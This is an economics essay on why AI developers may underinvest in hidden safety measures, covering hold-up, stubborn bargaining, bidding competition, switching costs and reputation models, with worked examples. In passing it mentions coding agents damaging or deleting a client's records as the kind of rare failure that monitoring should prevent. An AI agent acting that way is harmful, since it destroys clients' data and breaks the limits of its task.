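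Underadoption also occurs when the bank and the developer are not equally patient, but the range of prices it affects changes. In the running example, equal patience gives a range of 0.3 to 0.6. If the bank is more patient, the range is wider. With discount rates of 5 percent for the bank and 10 percent for the developer, the developer gets a third of the surplus and the range is 0.2 to 0.6. Reversing the rates narrows the range to 0.4 to 0.6, and nearly every developer then buys the measure at 0.35. To buy at that price, the developer needs 58 percent of the surplus, the same share as when the bank can see the measure.

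Developers can often choose among more than two levels of safety work. Pei and Vairo extend the theorem to several technologies and find that underadoption still occurs for some combinations of prices, but not all. In the running example, suppose the developer could also buy a half measure that lowers its cost to 0.5. If this measure cost less than 0.175, half the price of the full measure, the developer would earn more by buying it and demanding 1 whenever the bank made the low offer than by making either original choice. The outcome with 25 percent adoption would then no longer be an equilibrium. This could happen frequently, since the first steps of safety work often save the most per dollar.

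### Fanning's contrary result

Jack Fanning reached the opposite conclusion about delay at around the same time. Pei and Vairo describe his *Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2023) as showing that bargaining is efficient even when one bargainer has private information about its value and both may be obstinate. His model has no investment stage, but if hidden costs caused no delay, the developer would sell at the same price with or without the measure and keep the whole saving.

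Fanning's model assumes many possible costs close together, while Pei and Vairo's needs a large gap between neighbouring ones. Suppose developers' costs ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 in steps of 0.05. If the bank made an offer between two steps, every developer that could profitably accept it would bargain as though it had the highest cost in that group. The bank could gain at most 0.05, less than the 0.1 it gets by offering 0.9 to everyone.

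Uncertainty about incidents wouldn't by itself remove the gap between costs with and without the measure. If luck makes the cost vary between 0.1 and 0.3 with the measure and between 0.7 and 0.9 without it, the bank can still make an offer between 0.3 and 0.7. Fanning's assumption becomes realistic when developers have many partial measures in place and their costs fill that range.

The other difference is that Fanning rules out developers that demand everything. Fanning assumes that no ordinary bargainer is ever exactly indifferent between accepting a commitment type's price and leaving, which excludes a developer committed to a price of 1 because the bank would gain nothing by accepting. If the highest possible demand were 0.99, a bank that was sure the developer would never give in would accept immediately. Developers with the measure would then copy that demand, and the low offer would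 no longer separate the two kinds.

Pei and Vairo reply that a bargainer should be able to build a reputation for any demand it keeps repeating. Their result still holds with any other commitment types added, as long as each type sticks to one price. But it seems odd for so much to depend on whether someone might demand 100 percent of the surplus or only 99.

With realistic numbers, the difference is probably smaller than in the theorems, which both apply to the limit where commitment types almost vanish. Suppose the highest demand is 0.99 and a bank that offers 0.6 has a 1 percent chance of being committed. A developer that has the measure and demands 0.99 gives in very slowly, since the bank has only 0.01 to gain by accepting. By the concession-rate formulas, the bank won't accept at once if such developers make up at least about 11 percent of those demanding 0.99. A developer without the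 measure would still lose about half its surplus to delay. Adoption would be roughly 30 percent instead of 25, so the problem would be only slightly milder.

The cost gap therefore seems the more important of the two differences. It depends on the technology, so researchers could in principle measure it, but they could hardly test whether a committed developer would ask for 99 or 100 percent.

### Which safety measures fit

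The theorem applies only to measures that reduce the developer's own costs. It therefore covers training that prevents wrong answers only if those answers cost the developer money, and it covers protection against criminal misuse of the model only to the extent that misuse does.

Among own-cost measures, the argument best fits a large system that does little good until it is complete. For example, a developer that sells coding agents might build a monitoring centre, staffed at all hours, that can stop an agent before it damages a client's data. A half-sized centre that closes at night might prevent far fewer than half of the incidents. Extra log reviews or another week of testing fit less well, because the developer can buy them in small amounts and fill the gap between low and high costs. Very cheap fixes don't fit either, because the developer buys them even if it expects the low offer.

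The problem is worst for systems that are barely worth selling without protection. Suppose the monitoring centre costs 0.4 and lowers the cost of serving the bank to 0.2. If serving the bank would cost 0.8 without the centre, a quarter of developers build it. If it would cost 0.95, because unmonitored agents cause more damage, only about 6 percent do, even though the centre now saves 0.75 instead of 0.6. A deal without the centre is worth only 0.05, so the bank loses very little if a developer without one rejects its low offer.

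Pei and Vairo note that the theory also covers a seller deciding whether to let its costs rise. A developer that already has a monitoring team can reassign the staff to other work. Customers would hardly notice this, though they might notice a cancelled launch. If keeping the team costs more than half of what it saves but less than all of it, the developer has the same reason to cut the team as another developer has not to hire one.

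No one has tested these predictions with data from AI companies, and the evidence from farming is only suggestive. Pei and Vairo cite a survey of farmers in Pakistan by Ali and Abdulai (2010), which found that only 62 percent of large landholders in Punjab had adopted the cheaper-to-grow cotton. Adopters were more likely to belong to organisations with bargaining power, which is consistent with fear of hold-up discouraging other farmers. But such organisations may also spread information or help with credit, and Pei and Vairo acknowledge that poor access to credit is another possible explanation. A convincing test would have to compare developers that face the same costs but bargain differently with their customers.

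## Several developers competing for one deal

So far the bank has negotiated with a single developer, but a large customer often asks several for bids. A developer's price then depends on what its rivals can charge, and the bank can walk away from talks that go badly.

Suppose two developers bid for the contract in the running example. Each first decides in secret whether to pay 0.35 for the own-cost measure, which lowers the developer's cost of serving the bank from 0.8 to 0.2. They then openly underbid each other until one drops out, and the bank buys from the remaining developer at the last price.

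No developer will bid below its own cost of serving the bank, so the price stops at the loser's cost. If neither has the measure, the price is 0.8 and the winner makes nothing. If both have it, the price falls to 0.2, the winner makes nothing on the sale, and each loses the 0.35 it spent on the measure. But if only one has the measure, its rival drops out at 0.8. The developer with the measure then keeps the whole saving of 0.6 on the sale, which leaves 0.25 after paying for the measure.

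The measure therefore earns something only for a developer whose rivals all lack it. Let *x* be the adoption probability and *n* the number of developers. Each of the *n* − 1 rivals lacks the measure with probability 1 − *x*, so all of them lack it with probability (1 − *x*)^(*n* − 1). In a symmetric equilibrium, where every developer adopts with the same probability, the measure must earn on average exactly what it costs:

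(1 − *x*)^(*n* − 1) = price of the measure / saving = 0.35/0.6 ≈ 0.583

With two developers, *x* is 1 − 0.583, or about 0.42. With three, 1 − *x* is the square root of 0.583, or 0.764, so *x* is about 0.24. These figures are illustrative and assume identical developers and a single contract.

| Developers bidding | Chance that each has the measure | Chance that at least one has it | Chance that all have it | Total gain |
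|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 66% | 17% | 0.304 |
| 3 | 24% | 55% | 1.3% | 0.285 |
| 5 | 13% | 49% | Almost 0 | 0.274 |
| 10 | 6% | 45% | Almost 0 | 0.267 |

When a single developer and the bank each hold out for the other to give in, the developer adopts the measure 25 percent of the time, and the total gain is 0.2. With two developers bidding, both the adoption probability and the total gain are higher. With three, each developer's adoption probability falls back to nearly 25 percent, but the total gain is still higher than with one. The developers only break even on average, so the bank gets the entire gain and does better with two bidders than with three.

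Sealed bids lead to the same adoption probabilities. A developer without the measure bids 0.8, and one with it bids between 0.55 and 0.8, because it doesn't know whether it has a low-cost rival. Its average profit on the sale is again 0.35.

Secrecy matters much less here than with one developer, because the rivals' costs determine the price. The developer would keep the same amount even if the bank knew its cost, as long as the bank took the lowest bid.

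When two developers bid, subsidies and more effective measures also raise adoption, as one would expect. A subsidy of 0.04 raises adoption from 42 to 48 percent, though it has almost no effect on a single developer in a contest of obstinacy. A more effective measure, one that lowers the cost to 0.1, raises adoption to 50 percent with two developers but lowers it to about 22 percent with a single developer.

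### When only one developer invests

In a better equilibrium, exactly one developer buys the measure. That developer makes 0.25 after paying for the measure, and any rival that also bought it would lose 0.35, so no developer would gain by changing its plan. The total gain is 0.45, the most possible in this example. With two developers, there are two such equilibria, one for each possible investor.

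Developers may find it hard to settle which of them invests. Each wants to be the one that does, and because the measure is hidden, either can claim to have it without paying for it. Both have a reason to make this claim, since a rival that believes it stays out. If one developer is an established supplier with a well-known monitoring team, that might settle who invests, because everyone already expects its costs to be low. The bank would then pay 0.8 and gain only 0.2, less than the 0.304 it expects when both developers choose at random.

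When the two developers choose at random, both buy the measure 17 percent of the time, wasting 0.35 each time, and neither buys it 34 percent of the time, forgoing a gain of 0.25 each time. These mistakes account for all of the difference between 0.45 and 0.304.

For this one contract, a second developer's measure is a waste because only the winner serves the bank. The open bidding selects a developer with the measure whenever there is one, so the bank's exposure depends on the chance that at least one developer has it. The public's exposure also depends on the losing developers if they sell their models to other customers. With three bidders, the chance that at least one has the measure is 55 percent, but on average more than three quarters of the developers lack it. If the measure also protects model weights, a thief can choose the least protected developer, and the chance that all three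 are protected is about 1 percent. The calculation leaves out any savings the developers might make on their other customers, which would give them a further reason to buy the measure.

### If the bank haggles with the winner

The result holds only if the bank accepts the outcome of the bidding. Suppose one developer has the measure, its rivals drop out at 0.8, and the bank works out that the winner's cost is 0.2. The bank could then ask for a lower price. Buying from a rival at 0.8 would leave it with 0.2, but an even split with the winner would leave it with 0.4. The price would therefore fall to 0.6, the same as if the rivals didn't exist.

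When only one developer has the measure, it now makes 0.4 on the sale instead of 0.6. Replacing 0.35/0.6 with 0.35/0.4 in the formula lowers adoption to 12.5 percent with two developers and about 6 percent with three. A government agency required to accept the lowest bid could therefore get more safety spending than a company that can keep haggling.

### Competition as a cure for hold-up

*Does Competition Solve the Hold-up Problem?* (Felli and Roberts, 2015) uses a more general model to study whether competition gives investors the right incentives. Two groups invest, and then one group bids for partners in the other. The bidders, who correspond to the developers here, invest efficiently given what everyone else has done, because each bidder has to beat only the runner-up and keeps the gain from any further improvement.

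In the running example, a developer has cut its cost to 0.2 and faces rivals at 0.8. If extra log reviews would save another 0.05, the price would stay at 0.8 and the developer would keep the whole 0.05. It would therefore keep spending until an extra dollar spent saved only one dollar, whereas under the even split it would stop when an extra dollar still saved two.

The party that receives the bids invests less efficiently. It invests as though it were going to work with the runner-up, because the runner-up's offer determines what it gets. Suppose reorganising the bank's customer records would cost 0.25 and make the winner's system worth 0.3 more but the runner-up's only 0.2 more. The bank wouldn't do the work, because it would gain only 0.2.

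Felli and Roberts show that this loss is limited under some conditions but can spread under others. If developers outnumber customers, some developer expects to win no customer and invests nothing. The least attractive customer then has only that developer to fall back on, so it may not invest either. This gives the developer that serves it less reason to invest, and that developer is the fallback for the second least attractive customer. When each side's investment is worth much more if the other side also invests, underinvestment can spread all the way up the market.

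Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite (2000), in *Efficient Non-Contractible Investments in Large Economies*, consider markets so large that no single participant affects anyone else's terms. Efficient investment is then always an equilibrium, even if nobody can sign a contract beforehand, but it may not be the only one. In one of their examples, the more able participants invest too little because none can find a partner who has invested enough to justify investing more. In another equilibrium of the same example, the less able participants invest too much. The underinvestment disappears if participants differ enough in ability.

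An AI market could get stuck in this way. Banks might not train staff to act on alerts from a developer's monitoring centre because no developer runs one, while developers don't build one because no bank would act on the alerts. Both sides would gain if both invested, but neither gains by investing first. Having more developers bid doesn't solve this, because the banks still haven't trained their staff.

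In small markets, the return on an investment also depends on how the parties happen to divide the gains. Cole and colleagues illustrate this with two buyers and two sellers, where a pair's surplus is the product of the partners' qualities. A seller whose partner has quality 2 raises its own quality from 2 to 3, so the pair's surplus rises from 4 to 6. If the pair splits the surplus equally, the seller gains only 1 and may underinvest. But the other seller, who has the same quality and a better partner, would get more, so the first seller could offer that partner a better deal. Two divisions that rule this out give the first seller a gain of 2.5, which is too much, or 2, which equals the increase in surplus and is exactly right. In a companion paper, *Efficient Non-Contractible Investments in a Finite Economy* (2000), they prove that there is always some rule for dividing the gains that supports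 efficient investment, but that natural rules can lead to too much or too little.

Only a few developers work at the frontier of AI, so the small-market results seem more relevant than the large-market ones. In the example with two bidders, developers receive the full value of what they add, given what their rivals have done, and their losses come from failing to coordinate. The hold-up problem returns when the bank can keep bargaining after the bids are in.

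### What a rival does to a stubborn bargainer

An outside option is what a party gets by leaving the negotiation. The bank's could be an offer from a rival developer, and the developer's could be another customer who wants the same computing capacity.

Suppose the developer keeps demanding 0.9 while a rival would sell at 0.8. Even if the bank were sure that the developer would never lower its price, it would buy from the rival, so the developer would lose the sale by pretending to be obstinate. Compte and Jehiel (2002), in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, prove that when opting out is better than accepting the other side's inflexible demand, each party reveals that it is an ordinary bargainer as soon as possible. Neither tries to outwait the other, and they agree on the Rubinstein price.

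This removes the delay but doesn't solve the hold-up problem. If the bank can see that the developer's cost is 0.2, the even-split price is still 0.6, and the developer still gives the bank half of any further saving. A rival's offer changes the price only if it is better for the bank than the even split. An offer of 0.8 has no effect because the bank can already get 0.6, while an offer of 0.4 would force the developer down to 0.4.

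*The power of outside options in the presence of obstinate types* (Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen, 2022) reports a laboratory test in which outside options reduced imitation of obstinate bargainers and brought timely agreement, but only when the participants shared a view of what counted as obstinate. Companies negotiating over a new kind of AI service may not share one, since they have few earlier deals to compare.

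If only the bank has a good alternative, its stubbornness becomes more effective. *Bargaining and Reputation in Search Markets* (Atakan and Ekmekci, 2014) studies a market where the parties bargain in pairs, and an earlier version (2009) analyzes this case. A party that would rather leave than give in never gives in, so the other party has no reason to build a reputation and accepts the demand. A bank that insisted on paying 0.3, and could leave if refused, would pay 0.3. A developer with the measure would then make 0.1 on the sale and lose 0.25 overall.

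Atakan and Ekmekci focus on where the outside option comes from. Compte and Jehiel's model fixes its value, but in a real market, a bank that leaves one developer has to start negotiating with another, who may be just as stubborn. Stubborn bargainers who never found a partner would accumulate in the market and make leaving less attractive. In equilibrium, the outside option is therefore never good enough to deter stubborn bargainers, and some ordinary bargainers accept their terms.

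The result depends on the relative numbers of buyers and sellers entering the market. If the numbers are equal, both sides imitate stubborn bargainers. Atakan and Ekmekci construct an equilibrium with long delays and occasional breakdowns, which persist even when truly stubborn bargainers are very rare. If one side is scarcer, only that side can profit from stubbornness, and its stubborn members set the terms for everyone.

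Suppose stubborn bargainers on the scarce side demand 70 percent of the surplus. If large contracts are scarcer than developers, a developer keeps 30 percent of what the measure saves, or 0.18, and doesn't buy it. If computing capacity is short and customers are queuing for developers, a developer keeps 70 percent, or 0.42, so it buys the measure. This example extends Atakan and Ekmekci's division of the surplus to investment, which they don't include. It suggests that a shortage of AI suppliers could raise both prices and spending on own-cost measures.

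### Why rivals may not cut their prices

Competition could also fail to lower the price. *Searching for a Bargain* (Özyurt, 2014) models two sellers who post prices for the same product and a single customer who either accepts one or visits the sellers in turn to haggle. The product costs nothing to make and is worth 1 to the customer. Each party has a small chance of being obstinate, and moving between sellers costs the customer very little. Ordinary price competition would drive the price to zero. Özyurt finds that a price of zero is always possible, but that much higher prices can also survive.

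Price cuts fail because the customer takes them as a sign that the seller won't go any lower. Suppose ordinary sellers are expected to post 0.3 and one of them posts 0.25. The customer concludes that this seller is obstinate, so it visits the other seller first and offers almost nothing, with 0.25 as its fallback. If the other seller is ordinary, it accepts, so the seller that cut its price rarely makes the sale.

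The customer also finds it hard to leave a seller, even though it would lose little by moving. Its threat to leave is credible only if it has a strong reputation for obstinacy, which it can build only by staying and refusing to give in. Sometimes it gives in before then and pays the posted price. Özyurt calls this a lock-in effect of reputation.

When obstinacy is very rare and everyone is equally patient, the highest price sellers can sustain is 1/(1 + *NK*), where *N* is the number of sellers and *K* is the logarithm of a seller's chance of being obstinate divided by the logarithm of the customer's chance. The next table gives the result for two cases.

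| Sellers | Equal chances of obstinacy (*K* = 1) | Sellers 1 in 100, customer 1 in a million (*K* = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

Higher prices would reduce the loss for two developers that both bought the measure. With equal chances of obstinacy, they could sell at up to 0.47 instead of 0.2. Each would win half the time and earn at most 0.13 on average, so the second measure would still not pay for itself. Özyurt takes the sellers' costs as given, and the result also requires each seller to see how the customer deals with the other. Developers often can't see this in private negotiations over AI services, and Özyurt finds that such secrecy gives sellers even more power over the price.

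### When the developer can walk away

Gul's solution to hold-up, in which the bank keeps raising its offer and almost every developer adopts the hidden measure, may fail if the developer has an outside option. In Board and Pycia's (2014) *Outside Options and the Failure of the Coase Conjecture*, a seller who makes all the offers to a buyer with an outside option charges the monopoly price in every period.

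With the roles reversed, the bank makes all the offers and the developer can earn a small profit elsewhere, say 0.01. Suppose the bank offers 0.21. A developer without the measure can hope for at most 0.81 later, which would leave it a profit of 0.01. It can earn that elsewhere today, so it leaves at once. The bank then knows that any developer that stays has low costs, so it has no reason to raise its offer. Developers with the measure therefore have no reason to wait, and the bank's first offer is effectively final. Adoption falls from almost 100 percent to 0.19/0.79, or about 24 percent, because of an alternative worth only 0.01.

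Fanning (2022), in *Outside options, reputations, and the partial success of the Coase conjecture*, objects that this depends on one side making all the offers. A party that can make counteroffers may expect more than its outside option, so it has a reason to keep negotiating. He also cites Hwang and Li, who find that the original Coase conjecture can survive if the outside option arrives at a random time and both sides can see it arrive. A developer that might find another customer would then be better protected than one that already has a modest offer.

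In Fanning's own model, a seller faces a buyer whose value and outside option it doesn't know. Both sides can name a price, and there is a small chance that either is obstinate. In the published version, *Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026), this chance of obstinacy keeps the seller's price no higher than the larger of the lowest possible outside option and half the lowest possible value. The buyer immediately accepts or leaves, so obstinacy causes little delay.

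The harm comes from lost deals. In Fanning's example, the product is worth 1 to every buyer and costs the seller nothing, and the buyers have outside options spread evenly between 0 and 1. The seller charges about 0.5, and the half of buyers with better alternatives leave. All of them could have gained from a deal at a lower price, so a quarter of the possible gains are lost. An AI developer that doesn't know what rivals have offered the bank could lose the contract in the same way, even if it has the safety measure and they don't.

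### After the bank has chosen

Oliver Williamson pointed out that competition before a contract can turn into dependence afterwards, a change he called the fundamental transformation. Many suppliers may bid at first, but once the customer has adapted to the winner, the losing bidders are no longer equal alternatives. The bank might connect the chosen model to its customer records, train its staff to use it, and obtain internal approval for each task. Switching to another model would mean repeating much of that work.

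Suppose the bank and its supplier renegotiate the price after a year, and the bank can now see whether the supplier has the measure. Rivals without the measure would serve the bank at 0.8, but switching would cost the bank *k*. A supplier without the measure can therefore charge 0.8 + *k*, but no more than the even-split price of 0.9. A supplier with the measure would charge 0.6 and make 0.4. The measure is therefore worth 0.4 − *k* to the supplier when *k* is below 0.1, and 0.3 when *k* is higher.

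The supplier pays 0.35 for the measure only if the switching cost *k* is below 0.05, or $5 million on a contract worth $100 million to the bank. A low switching cost encourages the investment because it removes the profit that a supplier could make without the measure. If the measure is hidden and *k* is 0.2 or more, the bank gains nothing from leaving for a rival at 0.8. The supplier and the bank are then in the same position as a single developer and its buyer, with adoption at 25 percent.

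There seems to be no good public estimate of what it costs a large customer to change AI suppliers. The cost may be small for a bank that sends a model short questions and reads the answers, since it can send the same questions to another model and compare. A bank whose AI agents make changes in its own systems would have to repeat its tests and approvals, and its staff would have to learn the new model's typical mistakes. The cost probably varies so much between uses that an industry average would be a poor guide to the cost for a particular contract.

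For an own-cost measure, a price that is binding for the whole contract would preserve the outcome of the bidding. But AI systems change quickly, so a bank may not want to commit to today's model at today's price.

The bank could instead keep switching cheap by dividing its work between two developers. But if the measure costs the same however much work a developer has, a developer with half the contract would save only 0.3, so it wouldn't pay 0.35 for the measure even if it kept the whole saving. A bank that wants both a fallback and an investment in safety would do better to give one developer most of the work, since that developer's saving would exceed 0.35 if its share were above 58 percent.

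### Hidden benefits to the bank

A hidden measure that benefits the buyer earns a single developer nothing, and competition doesn't change that. For example, safety training might cost 0.35 and raise the model's value to the bank from 1 to 1.6. If the bank can't tell which developers have done the training, it compares only their prices, and a developer that has done it is 0.35 worse off.

Competition makes underinvestment worse if the safer model also costs more to run. Suppose a second model has to check each answer, which raises the cost of serving the bank from 0.8 to 0.85. Without rivals, a conscientious developer could sell the checked model at 0.9 and make 0.05. If rivals bid 0.8, it must either sell at a loss or lose the contract. The bank ends up with an unchecked model, although it would have been willing to pay for the checks. A developer that pays for a measure to protect third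 parties faces the same problem, whether or not the bank can see the measure, unless the bank or the law rewards that protection.

If the bank could see the training, competition would help. If only one developer had done it, that developer could charge up to 1.4, because the bank would gain 0.2 either way. The developer would then keep the full 0.6. The earlier formula would apply, with adoption at 42 percent for two developers and 24 percent for three. Felli and Roberts, and Cole and colleagues, study visible investments like this, so their encouraging results don't carry over to a benefit that the bank can't check before it buys.

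### The missing model

No published model appears to combine hidden investment, obstinate bargainers and several sellers. Pei and Vairo model the first two, but with only one seller. Özyurt models several obstinate sellers, but their costs are fixed. The models of competition and investment leave out obstinacy.

A combined model might well have less delay than Pei and Vairo's, in which the bank waits because it has no other supplier. With a rival available at 0.8, the bank would leave a developer that demanded the bank's entire value, and an equally costly supplier would serve it without delay. But because the bank would then lose so little from a refusal, it could open with a low offer every time. Developers would lose the occasional high offer that rewards them for having the measure. If they could expect only 0.6 with the measure and nothing without it, the haggling calculation would apply,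 and with two developers adoption would be nearer 12.5 percent than 42 percent.

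## Repeated sales and a reputation for safe products

In a single sale, a hidden measure that benefits the buyer earns the developer nothing, whether or not the developer has rivals. But a bank that renews its contract every year learns about the model by using it. If the bank finds that the developer has cut corners and leaves, the developer loses its profit on all later sales. The threat of that loss can make it worthwhile for the developer to do safety work that no contract covers. The reputation that matters here is for quality rather than for stubborn bargaining.

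Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, work out when the threat of losing future sales is enough to stop a firm from cheating on quality. They assume that no court enforces promises about quality, and that customers tell each other everything, so a firm that cheats one customer loses them all. Even then, the threat fails if competition has pushed the price down to cost. A firm that makes no profit on future sales loses nothing when its customers leave, so it takes the one-off gain from cheating. Customers foresee this and pay only for the quality they can check before buying. They can trust a firm to provide more only if its price is far enough above its costs.

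### How large the margin must be

Suppose the measure costs the developer *k* each year, for example to repeat its safety training on every new version of the model. Let *m* be its yearly profit margin after paying for the measure, and let *q* be the chance that customers discover within a year that it has skimped. Once customers find out, the developer makes no further profit. The discount factor *d* is what a dollar of next year's profit is worth today.

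Skimping for a year saves *k*. With probability *q*, it costs the developer *m* in every later year, which is worth *dm* + *d*²*m* + … = *dm*/(1 − *d*) today. The developer keeps paying for the measure if the expected loss is at least as large as the saving:

*q* · *dm*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *k*, or *m* ≥ (1 − *d*)*k*/(*dq*)

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, reaches an equivalent formula, in which the margin is the cost saved times the interest rate, divided by the chance of detection.

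With *d* = 0.9 and *k* = 1, the developer needs a margin of 0.11 if customers always find out, and 11.1 if they find out one time in a hundred. The price also has to cover the cost of the measure, so customers will pay enough only if the measure is worth at least *k* + *m* to them.

| Chance that customers find out in a year | Margin needed per dollar of safety spending | What the measure must be worth to customers, per dollar |
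|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 1.22 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 1.56 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 2.11 |
| 1% | 11.1 | 12.1 |

The buyer-benefit measure from the earlier examples costs 0.35 and raises the bank's value from 1 to 1.6, so each dollar spent on it adds 1.71 in value. If rivals sell models without it at their cost of 0.8, the bank will pay up to 1.4 for a model with it. That model costs the developer 0.8 + 0.35 = 1.15, so its margin is at most 0.25. This margin is enough to deter the developer from skimping only if customers have at least a 16 percent chance each year of discovering it.

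Shapiro argues that competition from new developers doesn't remove this margin, because a new firm has no reputation yet and must start at the price of a low-quality product. If customers always find out, a new developer that pays 1 for the measure loses 1 in its first year and then earns 0.11 a year, which is worth exactly 1 at the outset. The published version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), therefore describes the premium as also compensating sellers for their investment in reputation. In Klein and Leffler's account, firms instead spend the expected profit on things they can't resell, such as advertising a brand name. That spending works like collateral, because its value disappears if customers leave.

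The threat also depends on the developer expecting to stay in business. If everyone knows which year will be its last, it will skimp in that year because it has no later sales to lose. Customers will then pay only for the minimum that year, so the developer also has nothing to lose by skimping the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Klein and Leffler note that trust can survive if customers know only that the firm will close some day. But a high chance of closing soon raises the margin the developer needs. A developer with an even chance of failing within the year should count next year's profit at 0.45 instead of 0.9, and then needs a margin of 1.22 even if customers always find out about skimping.

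### Why rare failures are the hard case

The prospect of repeat business encourages a developer to fix frequent failures, such as wrong answers that a bank's customers complain about every week. It is a weak incentive to invest in measures against rare failures, such as the theft of the model's weights or an agent deleting a client's records, because the developer can skip these measures for years without anything going wrong.

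The chance of detection is also lower than the chance of a failure. Suppose a developer without the measure has a serious failure in 5 percent of years, customers hear about half of these failures, and they can trace 40 percent of those to the missing measure. Then *q* is only 1 percent, and the measure has to be worth 12 times its cost before customers will pay enough to deter the developer from secretly skipping it. Many measures worth two or three times their cost would go unfunded.

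Late discovery does less harm than unlikely discovery. If skimping is always discovered, but only after five years, Shapiro's formula for delayed detection gives a margin of 0.69 in the example. That is far less than the 11.1 when discovery is unlikely, because the developer still expects to be penalized for skimping.

Customers can raise the chance of detection by sharing what they know. If a hundred customers each have an independent 1 percent chance of noticing the problem, the chance that at least one notices is 63 percent, and the margin needed falls from 11.1 to 0.18. But customers would have to publicise failures that they might prefer to keep quiet. Sharing also doesn't help with a single event that would affect everyone at once, such as the theft of weights that all customers rely on. An auditor could raise the chance of detection without waiting for a failure.

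A measure that protects only third parties is even harder to fund through repeated sales. Customers who discover that the developer skipped it will leave only if they care about the people it would have protected or fear being associated with the harm.

### How a price war can remove the margin

Klein and Leffler rule out a price war by assuming that customers refuse any price too low to make quality worthwhile for the seller, because they expect a seller charging less to skimp on it. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, asks whether sensible customers would refuse.

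Suppose a developer has five customers, skimping on safety would save 1 per customer, and customers always find out if it skimps. At a margin of 0.11, a customer who stays is worth 1 in future profit, the same amount that skimping would save. If the developer cuts its price by 0.05 for one year, it wins two of a rival's customers, who stay when the price returns to normal. Its profit that year falls from 0.56 to 0.43, but its future profits rise by 2.

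The two new customers have good reason to trust the offer. Skimping on all seven customers would save the developer 7 but cost it future profits worth 7, so the developer has as much reason to be careful as before. The low price doesn't affect this choice, because the developer collects it whether or not it skimps.

Every rival has the same reason to cut its price, so the margin can't last. Without it, no firm has enough reason to pay for the safety measure. Kranton proves that no equilibrium with high quality exists in this case if firms use pure strategies and don't respond to each other's past prices.

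Kranton's result holds only if price cuts win customers who stay. If the two new customers would leave after a year, skimping would save the developer 7 and cost it only 5. The customers would expect this and refuse the offer, so the margin could survive. Fluctuating demand can raise the margin a developer needs for a related reason. A developer with twice its usual number of customers this year has twice as much to gain from skimping, so under Kranton's formula it needs twice the margin.

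Firms could protect the margin by agreeing not to undercut each other. Kranton describes medieval guilds that inspected their members' goods and also limited competition between them. But American law rarely allows such agreements. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe construction. Such agreements can also harm customers, who may pay too much or go without, and Kranton doesn't claim otherwise.

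The evidence she collects from other industries is mixed. A 1990 study by Nancy Rose found that more profitable US airlines had better safety records, especially among small carriers. This fits the theory, but good management could also make an airline both safer and more profitable. Airlines are a useful comparison for AI because their accidents are rare. A 1989 study of routine legal services in Britain found that competition lowered prices and increased customer satisfaction.

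### How the freedom to leave can keep sellers careful

Hörner's *Reputation and Competition* reaches a more hopeful conclusion, starting from a weakness in reputation when a seller has no rivals. Customers see only outcomes, which depend partly on luck. After many good years, they become convinced that the seller is careful and blame any failure on bad luck, so the seller has little to lose by skimping on care.

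Rivals solve this problem because the customer can leave when another developer seems better, even if its own still seems good. Suppose a bank is 99 percent sure that its developer is careful, and a failure lowers that to 98 percent. With no alternative, the bank would stay and pay almost the same price. If it could switch to a developer with an unblemished record at the same price, even this small drop would be a reason to leave.

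In the equilibrium Hörner studies, customers leave after a single failure, so even careful firms lose their customers if they have bad luck. New firms sell below cost, and their prices rise as they build up a record. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, also finds that when customers judge quality imperfectly, a firm can profit from higher quality by having more customers. Better firms lose fewer customers to dissatisfaction and gain more through word of mouth.

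Hörner's result still requires a margin, and rare failures make it large. In the simpler version of his model, the margin for a long-established firm is eventually

(1 − *d*)/*d* × *k* × *a*/(*a* − *b*)

where *a* is the chance of a year without failure if the firm is careful and *b* is the chance if it isn't. With *d* = 0.9 and *k* = 1, a measure that raises this chance from 50 to 90 percent needs a margin of 0.25. One that raises it from 98 to 99 percent needs a margin of 11, because a clean record says almost nothing about whether the firm is careful. Hörner himself says that competition is unlikely to help when customers are poorly informed and quality is costly and hard to control. The simpler version also breaks down if switching is costly, since a small drop in confidence is then no longer enough to make a customer leave.

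### When some competition is better than none or a lot

Bar-Isaac (2004), in *Imperfect competition and commitment*, points out that competition lowers both what a firm earns with a good reputation and what it can still earn after losing that reputation. The incentive to be careful depends on the difference between the two. If a developer could still make *f* per year after customers found out that it had skimped on safety, the earlier condition would become *m* − *f* ≥ (1 − *d*)*k*/(*dq*).

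In Bar-Isaac's main model, one firm chooses its quality each period while its rivals always produce high quality. Customers learn the firm's choice after one period. In one of his examples, customers can trust the firm to produce high quality only if it has between 3 and 23 rivals. The next table applies his formulas to four cases, with profits multiplied by 1,000.

| Rivals | Gain from skimping once | Future profit lost by skimping | Can customers trust the firm? |
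|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.54 | 2.41 | No |
| 3 | 1.82 | 1.83 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.97 | Yes |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.39 | No |

With one rival, a firm that has lost its reputation still sells a lot, so the loss doesn't deter it. With 30 rivals, a good reputation earns too little to be worth protecting. The gains and losses differ by less than 6 percent in every row, so small changes to the assumptions could remove the effect. The example shows that an intermediate number of rivals can be best, but it can't be used to estimate that number for AI.

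Bar-Isaac also gives a case where a firm would earn more with four rivals than with three, because the extra rival makes the firm's promise of quality believable. A developer in that position would gain by licensing its technology to a competitor.

### What customers make of a low price

Kranton and Hörner differ on what customers conclude from a price cut. In Kranton's model, customers work out that a developer expecting normal prices next year still has reason to be careful, so they accept the offer. In Hörner's equilibrium, prices are already as low as they can be without making skimping worthwhile, and customers take any further cut as proof that the firm will skimp. A firm therefore gains no customers by cutting its price, and firms keep their margin. Hörner concedes that sophisticated customers could interpret the cut differently.

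Bar-Isaac assumes that customers learn nothing about quality from how much a firm sells, so enough rivals will remove the margin. Kranton, unlike Bar-Isaac, assumes that a firm earns nothing once customers have caught it, so competition can't make the punishment worse and can only reduce the reward for being careful.

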